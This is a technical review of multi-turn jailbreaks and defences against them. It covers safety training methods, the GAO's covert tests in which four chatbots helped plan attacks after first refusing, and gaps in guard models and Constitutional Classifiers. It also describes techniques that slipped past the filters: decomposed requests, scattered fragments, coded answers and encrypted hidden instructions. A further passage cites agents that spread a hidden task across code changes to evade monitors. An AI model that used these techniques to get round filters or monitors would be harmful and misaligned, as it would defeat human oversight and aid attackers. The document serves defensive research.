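For each answer $i$, one reward model scores helpfulness, $h_i$, and another scores safety, $s_i$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

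$$r_i=h_i\cdot s_i$$

In an example with invented numbers, a fully detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general answer that suggests safer alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, the highest of the three. Under the older scheme, the model had only the first two options.

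Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, and also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with an unclear purpose and by 10 points on malicious ones. But it had many other advantages over o3, so the smaller models are better evidence about the method. In that comparison, the new training improved safety on prompts with an unclear purpose and changed it little elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of answers from the model with the new training safe, against 87 percent for its counterpart, and preferred it for helpfulness far more often.

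The newer models' unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent for o3.

When harm builds up over many turns, withholding detail can delay or prevent the closure turn, even if the model never detects the plan.

The reward still falls short of the one in the three-answer example. Yuan and colleagues describe both scores as judgements of a prompt and the final response to it. The prompt could include earlier turns, but the policy they describe covers harmful material in the response, such as step-by-step guidance or help with troubleshooting. Three modest answers could each score 1 for safety and still combine into something harmful. Withholding detail may also deprive the honest developer of help they needed.

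Later work has tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. This is better for honest users, but it has no effect on a conversation in which every request is permitted.

### Training for multi-turn attacks

A more direct fix is to add hostile conversations to $D$. One method that Conley and Chang review, Multi-Turn Safety Alignment (2025), improves a model through repeated rounds of simulated attack. This fills a gap in the data, but the new data is limited by the person or model playing the attacker. If the simulated users mostly insist, flatter and escalate, the model gets practice with those tactics but not with a conversation made up of three calm questions about web development.

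The training method *TRACE* is meant to make models resist multi-turn attacks without using multi-turn training data. Its premise is that attacks can take many routes to similar harmful answers, so suppressing those answers after single requests should also help after long conversations. It trains on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, and processes them token by token (tokens are the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time).

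For the safe answer, the method compares the original model with a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. The fragments where the two disagree are the ones that express the refusal. The method emphasises these and the earlier fragments that lead up to them, so the opening of a refusal gets credit for what follows. For the harmful answer, it finds where the model has become most inclined to produce the bad text, and reduces the probability of that text and its most likely substitutes.

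*TRACE* had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of five open models and seven kinds of multi-turn attack. On average, 28.98 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 52.81 percent under earlier methods. Scores on two general tests of ability fell by at most 1.23 points.

The paper also derives a limit on the remaining risk, under stated assumptions:

$$\text{risk}\le\big[1-\rho\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\big]\,B+L$$

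Here $B$ is the risk the original model would pose in the conversations that the new model encounters, and $\rho$ is the share of $B$ that corresponds to some training request with the same harmful intent. $\Delta$ is the strength of the suppression, $\varepsilon$ is the loss in carrying it over from a single request to a conversation, and $L$ is any risk that training adds elsewhere. If half the risk has a counterpart in the training data ($\rho=0.5$) and training reduces that half tenfold, the limit is $0.55B+L$. Eliminating that half would only lower the limit to $0.5B+L$.

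$\rho$ is likely to be low for decomposition attacks. When an attack ends with a plainly harmful answer, the training set contains similar answers, but the third phishing answer may resemble only the good web-development advice there. The seven attacks lead towards answers that are unsafe in their own right, so the 28.98 percent is evidence about escalation and similar tactics but weak evidence about conversations whose last answer looks harmless.

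*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compared two methods that give safety its own term in training, so that an answer's helpfulness cannot simply outweigh its danger. The paper tested both on five multi-turn scenarios. In the dialogues it presents, its new method kept refusing, while the older Safe-RLHF resisted in one and disclosed unsafe procedural detail in another. The paper concludes that neither method is fully immune. Five scenarios are far too few to rule out a serious weakness, though they could reveal one.

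### The US government's covert tests

In the spring of 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini as consumer products, with whatever filters and monitoring their providers had added. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators posed as ordinary users and sought plans for a bombing from two of the platforms and for an attack on the electrical grid from the other two.

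All four platforms refused requests or showed some other sign of a safeguard, but each then supplied information that GAO judged sufficient to plan an attack, in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts.

In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published research, which failed on every platform. They succeeded after they began improvising based on the answers they received. This sequence matches the Cisco results.

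IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from its share of the tests run by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the company found three that fell short of its policies. If OpenAI graded the responses correctly, about 99 percent were acceptable when judged one at a time, yet GAO still obtained what it regarded as a viable plan.

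The figures fit two explanations equally well. The harm may have built up across many answers, or the three bad answers may have contained nearly everything that mattered, in which case a better filter on single answers would have stopped the plan. Outsiders cannot check which is right because GAO withheld its prompts for safety reasons. The techniques were also mixed, and Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists role-play, disguise and encoded text along with sequences of small, harmless-looking steps.

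MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators put the plans together from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. This is realistic, because a criminal would do the same, but it makes the models' contribution hard to measure. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and says the platforms' contribution was to assemble it in hours instead of weeks or months, but it ran no controlled test of this. Some of the material was wrong, including maps and the date of an event. With one test per platform and two different scenarios, the results can't be used to rank the four companies or estimate a failure rate. They do show that a determined user could get help from all four platforms after an initial refusal.

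The companies say their products have improved since. In Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, claims it has configured its models to refuse requests with criminal intent "even when that intent is hidden". OpenAI replayed the investigators' requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones that had led to the three bad answers and was generally more cautious with the rest. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The replay was also an easier test than the original, because the investigators had written their follow-up questions in response to the older model's answers and would have asked different ones if it had refused.

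## What input and output filters catch and miss

When safety training fails, a filter may still stop a harmful answer. How much it helps against harm that builds up over many turns depends on how much of the conversation it receives and what its makers trained it to detect.

### How a guard model works

A guard model receives a policy and a text, and classifies the text under that policy. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents the prompt format for its Llama Guard models. The policy is a numbered list of categories, such as violent crimes and privacy. The conversation comes next, followed by an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and list any violated categories.

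The verdict can also be a score. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so a developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score and block any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones.

An input filter runs before the model answers, so it has to predict what the answer would contain. An output filter can check the answer itself, but the answer may be hard to interpret without the question. Either filter can receive the whole conversation or only the latest message.

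A guard that judges the complete answer has the most evidence, but the user has to wait until the answer is finished. A guard can also judge the answer token by token as the model writes it. Qwen3Guard comes in both forms, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The generative version judges finished text. The streaming version scores the user's prompt and then each new token of the answer, so the surrounding software can stop the answer partway. Both versions choose between "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and the developer has to decide how to handle "controversial" text. The generative version also names the type of harm and reports whether the model refused, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models.

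Streaming helps with an answer that starts harmlessly and then turns harmful. It does nothing about earlier turns unless the developer supplies them.

### What common tools send to the guard

A developer who follows the official documentation will get quite different coverage from one tool to the next.

| Tool | Text the guard receives | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, version 2 onwards | The conversation | The last message from the user or the model |
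| Qwen3Guard, generative | A prompt or a finished answer | That prompt or answer |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | The prompt, then the answer as it grows | The text so far |
| NeMo Guardrails, example input check | The user's message | That message |
| NeMo Guardrails, example self-check of output | The model's answer | That answer |
| Amazon Bedrock, Converse interface | All messages, unless the developer marks some of them | The text of those messages, without tool calls or tool results |

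Llama Guard's input includes the conversation, but its instruction limits the assessment to "ONLY THE LAST" message from the chosen speaker. Meta added this restriction in the second version and has kept it in newer ones. It makes sense for ordinary moderation because it keeps one bad message from triggering a new alarm at every later turn. Earlier messages can still help the guard understand a question like "how do I do that?", but the instruction doesn't cover whether the messages are harmful when taken together.

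NeMo Guardrails is an NVIDIA library that places checks before and after a model. Developers have to write the guard's prompt themselves, and many presumably start from the examples. The example in NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, written for Google's guard ShieldGemma, has a slot for the user's input but none for the conversation history. An example output check in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* has a slot only for the model's answer, although Mintlify's *content safety* page describes another output check that can also access the user's message. Guards can often accept more than this. NVIDIA offers one that accepts several turns, so a developer could install a guard that can process a conversation but give it only one message at a time.

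Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has the opposite default. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the guardrail assesses every message in the request unless the developer marks particular content, in which case most filters skip the rest. One documented use of this marking is to check only the most recent message. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, offers this as a setting and recommends it for reducing costs in multi-turn conversations. With that setting on, the guardrail doesn't assess the earlier messages, which a defence against aggregate harm needs as evidence. The documentation specifies which text the filters assess but doesn't specify whether they weigh messages together, even when every message is included.

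The Bedrock guardrail also doesn't evaluate the arguments an agent sends to tools or the results the tools return. In the 72-message phishing trajectory, the agent uses tool calls to send the email and later the stolen financial data. The guardrail could evaluate the text in which the agent announced what it was about to do, but not the calls themselves.

### Existing guards on the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset

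A guard may miss harm that builds up over many turns because it receives only part of the exchange. But the guards that Shen and colleagues tested still missed most of this harm when given the full dialogue and the proposed answer.

Their test uses the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID), the source of the phishing conversation. The researchers took 400 harmful and 400 benign requests from the existing WildJailbreak collection, with half of each set about chemistry and half about cybersecurity. The benign requests share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. An automated attacker pursued each harmful request in conversation with a commercial model, basing its questions on the model's answers. The conversation ended when a judge model decided that the user had enough information, and that turn is the closure turn. The same program also held conversations about the benign requests until it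 had a full answer. With 20 conversations per request, the dataset has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign dialogues, each at least two turns long.

In every harmful dialogue in MTID, the attacker succeeded. The dataset therefore shows how filters handle attacks that safety training failed to stop, but not how often safety training fails. The researchers reserved 15 percent of the requests (60 harmful and 60 benign) for testing, which gave about 1,200 dialogues of each kind. Dialogues about the same request are similar, so the test set has fewer independent cases than dialogues.

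The table gives percentages of dialogues blocked. A harmful dialogue counts only if the block came at or before the closure turn.

| System | Benign, blocked | Harmful, blocked in time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, generative) | 13.7 | 21.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, reading a summary | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, reading a summary | 17.3 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 17.4 | 21.3 |
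| GPT-OSS-120B with instructions | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-4B with instructions | 24.7 | 29.2 |

In this test, Llama Guard 3 passed 99.8 percent of both the harmful and the benign dialogues, so it blocked almost nothing. Qwen3Guard passed 78.8 percent of the harmful dialogues and 86.3 percent of the benign ones. Even with "controversial" counted as a block, it was only about one and a half times as likely to block a harmful dialogue as a benign one. Qwen3Guard was the guard model that passed the phishing answer and blocked the dialogue on the sociology of drug trafficking at the first turn, which suggests that it reacted more to the topic than to what the answers would let someone do.

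Summarising the dialogue first barely changed the results, though it should in theory help a guard used to judging single texts by putting the scattered pieces in one place. With summaries, Qwen3Guard blocked benign and harmful dialogues at nearly the same rate, and Llama Guard blocked benign ones slightly more often than harmful ones. The summariser, Qwen3-4B, had instructions to focus on the key intent and content, but if a conversation is made to look like ordinary technical work, its summary probably will too.

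Part of the failure comes from how the question was worded. The researchers used each guard's own template, and Llama Guard's is worded to assess the last message. The general-purpose models in the table also had the full history, but the final question they were given was whether "this exchange" produces harmful content. *TRACE*, the scheme for grading hostile conversations, uses a better question in its own tests. It gives Llama Guard 3 the full conversation and tells it to consider what the user's requests are building towards.

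The guard's training also matters, and MTID allows a fairly clean comparison. TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues trained on the dataset, is built on Qwen3-4B and receives the same dialogue and proposed answer as the instructed Qwen3-4B in the last row. It blocked 82.3 percent of the harmful dialogues in time, against 29.2 percent for the untrained version, and blocked fewer benign ones. TurnGate had the advantage of learning from the same automated attacker that produced the test. Still, both systems use the same underlying model and receive the same input, so the difference has to come from the training. Giving more of the conversation to a classifier that learned to judge single items is therefore not enough.

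The test used the guards' verdicts at their standard settings. Llama Guard raised false alarms on only 0.2 percent of benign dialogues, so its threshold could have been much lower, but the results don't show what that would have caught. There is less reason to expect a lower threshold to help Qwen3Guard. When the attacker could change course after a block, its success rate against Qwen3Guard approached the rate with no defence as the number of attempts grew.

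### Two tests with different results

*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, joins the first one, two, three or more steps of a decomposed task and measures how often guards call the combined text unsafe. The guards receive only the task descriptions, with no record of what the agent does.

When shown only one step, no guard flagged more than 5 percent of the tasks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 22 percent with three steps and 35 percent with four, but only 27 percent with all of them. The three Qwen3Guard models followed the same pattern, flagging 15 to 17 percent with all the steps. More context helps up to a point, but the later steps may have added ordinary text that made the suspicious steps harder to detect. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the smallest, did as well as the 8-billion-parameter version. *AgentHazard* interprets this as a sign that the training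 data is the bottleneck, which agrees with the MTID comparison.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested guards on multi-turn conversations written by people and measured AUROC, the chance that a guard scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect guard gets 1. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, while a small Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695.

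These results are hard to reconcile if "multi-turn harm" is treated as a single thing. AUROC ignores timing and the choice of threshold, which explains some of the gap, but not why one score is nearly perfect and another nearly useless. Differences between the conversations probably explain more. If every harmful conversation in a benchmark contains at least one plainly harmful message, a guard trained on single messages will do well without combining evidence across messages. Other features of a conversation, such as its length, can also reveal its label. *Stateful Guardrails* did not use another set of conversations as its main comparison because their length was confounded with their label.

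A developer can test for this by running the guard on each message separately and comparing its score with the one it gets on whole conversations. If the scores are about the same, the benchmark isn't measuring aggregate harm, and a good score on it is weak evidence that the guard would catch the three phishing questions.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Filters do much better when a developer trains them for one well-defined danger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field and so could guide a novice through a long process.

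The team began with a constitution, a written list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. The example for chemical weapons prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote sample questions and answers for each category. The team expanded this set by translating, paraphrasing and disguising the samples, then trained the filters on the result. To cover a new threat, a developer edits the list and generates new data.

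One filter checked the user's input. Another read only the model's output and, at every token, estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, generation stopped.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, they submitted 113 reports. None succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. Some participants tried splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. The best reports mostly relied on harmless rewording, or on very long answers that gained points from the automated grader without necessarily being useful.

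The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a deployment fault that had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter raised an alarm. Any system that shows text before the check is complete, as Bedrock's asynchronous streaming mode can, carries the same risk. An alarm at the closure turn is of little use if the user has already read the last piece.

The team also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

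| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---:|
| None | 16 |
| Safety training | 14 |
| Safety training and input filter | 2 |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5 |

The first figure is low because the attackers often changed the questions so much that even an unprotected model's answer didn't count. Still, the filters stopped nearly everything that got past training.

The prototype achieved this but refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, too much for any company to accept. A later version aimed at chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. It blocked over 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for safety training alone. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so the filter would affect chemists more than the average user. But the evidence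 from human attackers comes from the prototype, whose extreme caution may have protected it.

### Reading the answer with its question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system with input and output filters set to thresholds suitable for ordinary use. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work.

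The successful attacks exploited the separation between the two filters. Some scattered fragments of a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking input, so that the input filter didn't recognise it but the model could reassemble it. Others got the model to answer in coded language that meant nothing to an output filter without the question. These attacks use decomposition within one message instead of across several turns. They also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one such attack and 49 percent under another. That difference is concerning because it suggests that an attacker could look for a version that reduces accuracy less.

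Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reads the answer in context as the model writes it. It works better than the earlier pair of filters but uses 50 percent more compute. Anthropic then reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute.

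In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that the model produces anyway as it reads and writes. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many. Of every 10,000 exchanges in ordinary traffic, the probe sends about 550 to the second classifier, and the whole system refuses about five.

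Training such a probe raises a small version of the problem of timing. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to say something dangerous. If the probe has to predict the final label at every token, it learns to give the shared paragraph a 50 percent chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_k)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

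Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\bar z_k$ is the probe's score at token $k$, averaged over the latest 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. The function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, $\mathrm{BCE}$ is the penalty for a wrong probability, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau=1$, a passage scoring 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one scoring −4. The probe can therefore score the opening paragraph as harmless without being penalised for harm that appears later. A high score in a harmless answer also gets a large weight, so it adds a large penalty.

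In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifiers' mistakes than those did with each other. The researchers chose the weights for the combination using the same data they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. On its own, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

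The table compares the four systems. Computing cost is relative to the original pair of filters.

| System | Cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

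The savings are large, and the refusal rates are low enough for everyday use. A rate of 0.05 percent per exchange would still interrupt about 1 percent of 20-turn conversations if refusals occurred independently, though some of those refusals may be warranted.

The improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. The three newer systems combined had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system, which is better evidence that reading question and answer together helps. The protected models also differed between tests, and the team changed the target questions and payments for the later tests.

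Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours, though one attack qualified as high-risk after 30 hours. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. An attacker with the resources of a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002 could presumably match that effort.

The target questions concerned CBRN weapons, and attackers earned credit for getting harmful detail in response. Blocking those answers doesn't show that a filter would stop a series of answers that are each permitted but add up to harm. The constitution may even make such a series harder to stop, because its permitted categories train the filter to allow explanations of basic chemistry. An exchange classifier could use the earlier conversation to recognise an explanation's purpose, but only if its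 training labels rewarded that.

### The filtering theorem

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no fast input filter can block every harmful prompt, even with better data and a larger budget.

Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing malicious prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem holds even if the filter's builders experiment with the model beforehand, but it assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals during use and that time-lock puzzles exist.

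A time-lock puzzle is a problem that its author can solve quickly and everyone else can solve only slowly. The usual example uses a number $n$ that is the product of two secret primes. The task is to start with a number $r$, square it $t$ times, and keep only the remainder after division by $n$ each time:

$$r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

With $n=33$, $r=2$ and $t=5$, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that $33=3\times 11$ can take a shortcut. They multiply $3-1$ by $11-1$ to get 20, then divide the exponent $2^5=32$ by 20 and keep the remainder, 12. Computing $2^{12}=4096$ also leaves 4 after division by 33. The shortcut saves nothing with such small numbers. But if $t$ is a billion and the primes are hundreds of digits long, the author, who knows the primes, still needs relatively few steps, while anyone else needs a billion squarings. Cryptographers believe that extra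 computers don't help, because each squaring uses the result of the one before.

In the proof, the attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction. The encrypted instruction and the puzzle together look like random digits. A program that generates text makes random choices, such as between "big" and "large", and the attacker hides the digits in a prompt by using them to make these choices. The resulting prompt looks statistically just like an innocent one.

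The model in the proof recovers the digits from the choice of words, takes the time needed to solve the puzzle, then decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell such prompts from harmless ones without breaking the cryptography.

The proof needs only one such model to exist, and Ball and colleagues built one for the purpose, with behaviour they describe as contrived. No ordinary chatbot looks for encrypted instructions in a user's choice of synonyms and spends a long time decrypting them. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often real attacks get past real filters, and it doesn't conflict with the low success rates against Constitutional Classifiers. Ball and colleagues argue, however, that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody used them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million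 from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The attacks that scattered fragments through a long input are a modest real example of the same principle. They worked because the model put the fragments together and the filter did not.

The proof also assumes that the filter has less time than the model. With as much time, the filter could solve the puzzle and read the instruction. Ball and colleagues consider this case uninteresting, because anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would otherwise have to explain why the filter itself can be trusted. This dismissal seems premature, since a company might well run two equally strong models and train one to help and the other to check. It might run the checker only on suspicious traffic, as in a cascade, but a fast external first stage would never escalate the prompts in the proof because they look innocent. The theorem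 also doesn't cover linear probes, because they read the model's internal activations.

Two further theorems also cover slower filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. A separate theorem on output filters describes answers whose harmfulness no efficient filter can detect, even one that runs longer than the model. The harm in these answers depends on solving a puzzle hidden in them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise in an answer. The model in the main theorem could still expose its hidden instruction by replying to it in plain language.

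Decomposition does not require cryptography. The three phishing questions are in plain text, and a filter could process them in a fraction of a second. More time would not help it distinguish a fraudster from an honest developer who sends the same text.

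## Building a monitor that reads the whole sequence

Most harmful conversations differ from honest ones somewhere, and a sequential monitor can search the whole record for the difference. Pramod and colleagues break the design of such a monitor into three choices. The view is the part of the trajectory that the monitor reads. The cadence is the set of points at which it judges the trajectory. The score is a number for how suspicious the trajectory looks at each point. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold the developer set.

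### What the monitor reads

A monitor can read anything from the latest message alone to everything so far, but seeing more doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 on agents that secretly work against their own developers. In one, monitors often did better when they saw less. In the other, an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that just had more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicious signs built up caught it.

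A monitor can score a shorter text without losing the early messages by dividing the work between two calls to a language model. In a design called extract-and-evaluate, the first call reads the whole record and copies out at least five passages that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. The second call sees only those passages and the user's first message, and produces the score.

Copying passages word for word, rather than summarizing them, may matter. Pramod and colleagues also built a monitor in which one role read the untrusted text and passed a summary to another role, which gave the verdict. This monitor assigned the highest possible score to about a quarter of benign trajectories. A check suggested that the summary largely caused this by priming the second role to find something bad.

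### The user's messages, or the answers too

A monitor can read only the user's messages, or it can be response-aware and read the model's answers as well. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a monitor that reads only the user's messages in 2025, and two later groups re-tested it. After each message, a language model receives a list of everything the user has asked so far and estimates the probability that the tasks together serve a malicious purpose. Shen and colleagues had the monitor block the turn whenever this probability exceeded 0.5.

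Running on GPT-5.2, this prompt-only monitor blocked 58.8 percent of the harmful dialogues in the dataset by the closure turn. It also blocked 35.2 percent of the benign ones, which is far too many. With the answers included, GPT-5.2 blocked 21.3 percent of the harmful dialogues and 17.4 percent of the benign ones, so it separated the two groups less well than it did with prompts alone.

The two monitors differed in their instructions as well as in whether they read the answers, so this result is not clear evidence against reading them. The prompt-only monitor had to judge what the tasks could achieve together, while the other had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. The prompt-only monitor's better question may have more than made up for not seeing the answers. TurnGate, the trained monitor, does not show whether reading the answers helps, because every trained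 system in the comparison reads them. The case for response-aware monitoring therefore rests mainly on the argument that the same questions can draw a dangerous answer from one model and a vague one from another.

In the phishing conversation, the user's second question was about defending transactions against replay attacks, in which a thief resends a valid payment message, and it mentioned phishing in passing. The prompt-only monitor blocked the conversation there, although the answer contained only defensive advice. The block stopped a fraudster one turn early, but a developer trying to protect customers from phishing might have asked the same question.

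A monitor that reads only the user's prompts can work very well for image generators. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads all the prompts so far before each new panel is drawn and checks whether they are hateful when taken together. It stopped 97.3 percent of the hateful stories before they were complete and wrongly stopped 1.82 percent of the harmless ones. The harmless stories were close copies of the hateful ones with the hateful meaning removed, so the monitor couldn't do well by flagging stories based on their subject alone.

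The same model caught only 67.5 percent of hateful stories when it judged the finished pictures instead. Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4 percent. The best method found for finished pictures, which describes them in words and then judges the description, reached 80.2 percent.

Some users supply the first picture themselves, and the prompts then leave out part of the story. When the monitor was also given that picture, it caught 92.6 percent of hateful stories and raised no false alarms on 990 harmless ones. There is less evidence for the prompt-only result, because its 110 hateful sequences are only 55 stories, each in two languages.

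Prompts work so well here because the user has to describe each picture, so the prompts already contain the story. But when a user asks a chat model for the last piece of a plan, only the answer contains that piece. A developer can therefore choose what the monitor reads based on which side of the conversation contributes the harmful part.

TurnGate also makes the user wait for the complete answer, while a monitor that reads only the prompts can decide before the model responds.

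### How often the monitor judges

A monitor can raise an alarm only when it makes a judgement, so the timing of its judgements limits how much harm it can prevent. In the Oxford trajectories, an agent usually announces what it is about to do, calls a tool and receives the result. A monitor that judges the announcement can still stop the tool call, while one that waits for the result can flag a phishing email only after it has been sent. A monitor that also judges the user's requests can act one step sooner, before the agent has agreed to anything.

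Frequent judgements take a lot of compute when the monitor reads the whole record, because it rereads the early messages every time. For a trajectory of 30 messages of equal length, a monitor that judges each message alone reads 30 messages' worth of text. One that rereads the whole record after every message reads $1+2+\dots+30=465$, or 15.5 times as much. For a trajectory of 72 messages, the ratio is 36.5. Judging only the agent's messages reduces the amount of text the monitor has to read.

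A language model may give the same trajectory a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, so Pramod and colleagues had most of their monitors score each point five times and used the average, which takes more compute. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the score also adds compute, because it can make the monitor's output ten to a hundred times longer.

### What the monitor scores

A monitor can judge whether the conversation so far points to a harmful purpose, or it can judge the agent's current action and use everything else as context. In a decomposition attack, the two methods usually give the same result, because the user wants something harmful and the agent is helping.

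Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. If an email tells the agent to transfer money to a stranger, and the agent ignores it and carries on with the user's work, the record contains a malicious instruction even though the agent has done nothing wrong. A monitor that judges content could therefore raise an alarm in a case where one that judges actions would not.

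### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to test both kinds of attack with the same monitors. It has 6,219 trajectories.

| Part | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decomposition | 582 | 583 |
| Decomposition with harmless requests mixed in | 582 | – |
| Copies of harmful trajectories that end in a refusal | – | 1,644 |
| Prompt injection | 1,881 | 947 |

The decomposition attacks come from the DecomposedHarm dataset, which splits each harmful goal into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The dataset contains only the user's messages, so a language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's side of each trajectory and invented the result of every tool call. For the harder version, the researchers went through the gaps between harmful requests and, with a 50 percent chance each time, inserted an unrelated harmless request.

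The injection part starts from recorded runs of AgentDojo, an existing test for agents. Each run was cut off around the point where the malicious instruction arrived, and Gemma 4 continued it from there. In the harmful continuations, the agent obeys the instruction. In the benign ones, it refuses and finishes the user's task.

They tested 17 configurations. Fourteen prompted general-purpose language models, nine of them with versions of the 2025 monitor's prompts. The other three used the guard models Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. Each monitor could flag at most 10 percent of the benign trajectories. The table shows seven of the configurations, all running on Gemma 4. It lists the percentage of harmful trajectories each one flagged and the percentage in which the first flag fell inside the harm window.

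| Reads | Judges | Decomposition: flagged | In window | Injection: flagged | In window |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current agent message | Agent's action | 78.4 | 33.4 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
| Everything so far | Intent of all the tasks | 95.6 | 16.6 | Over budget | – |
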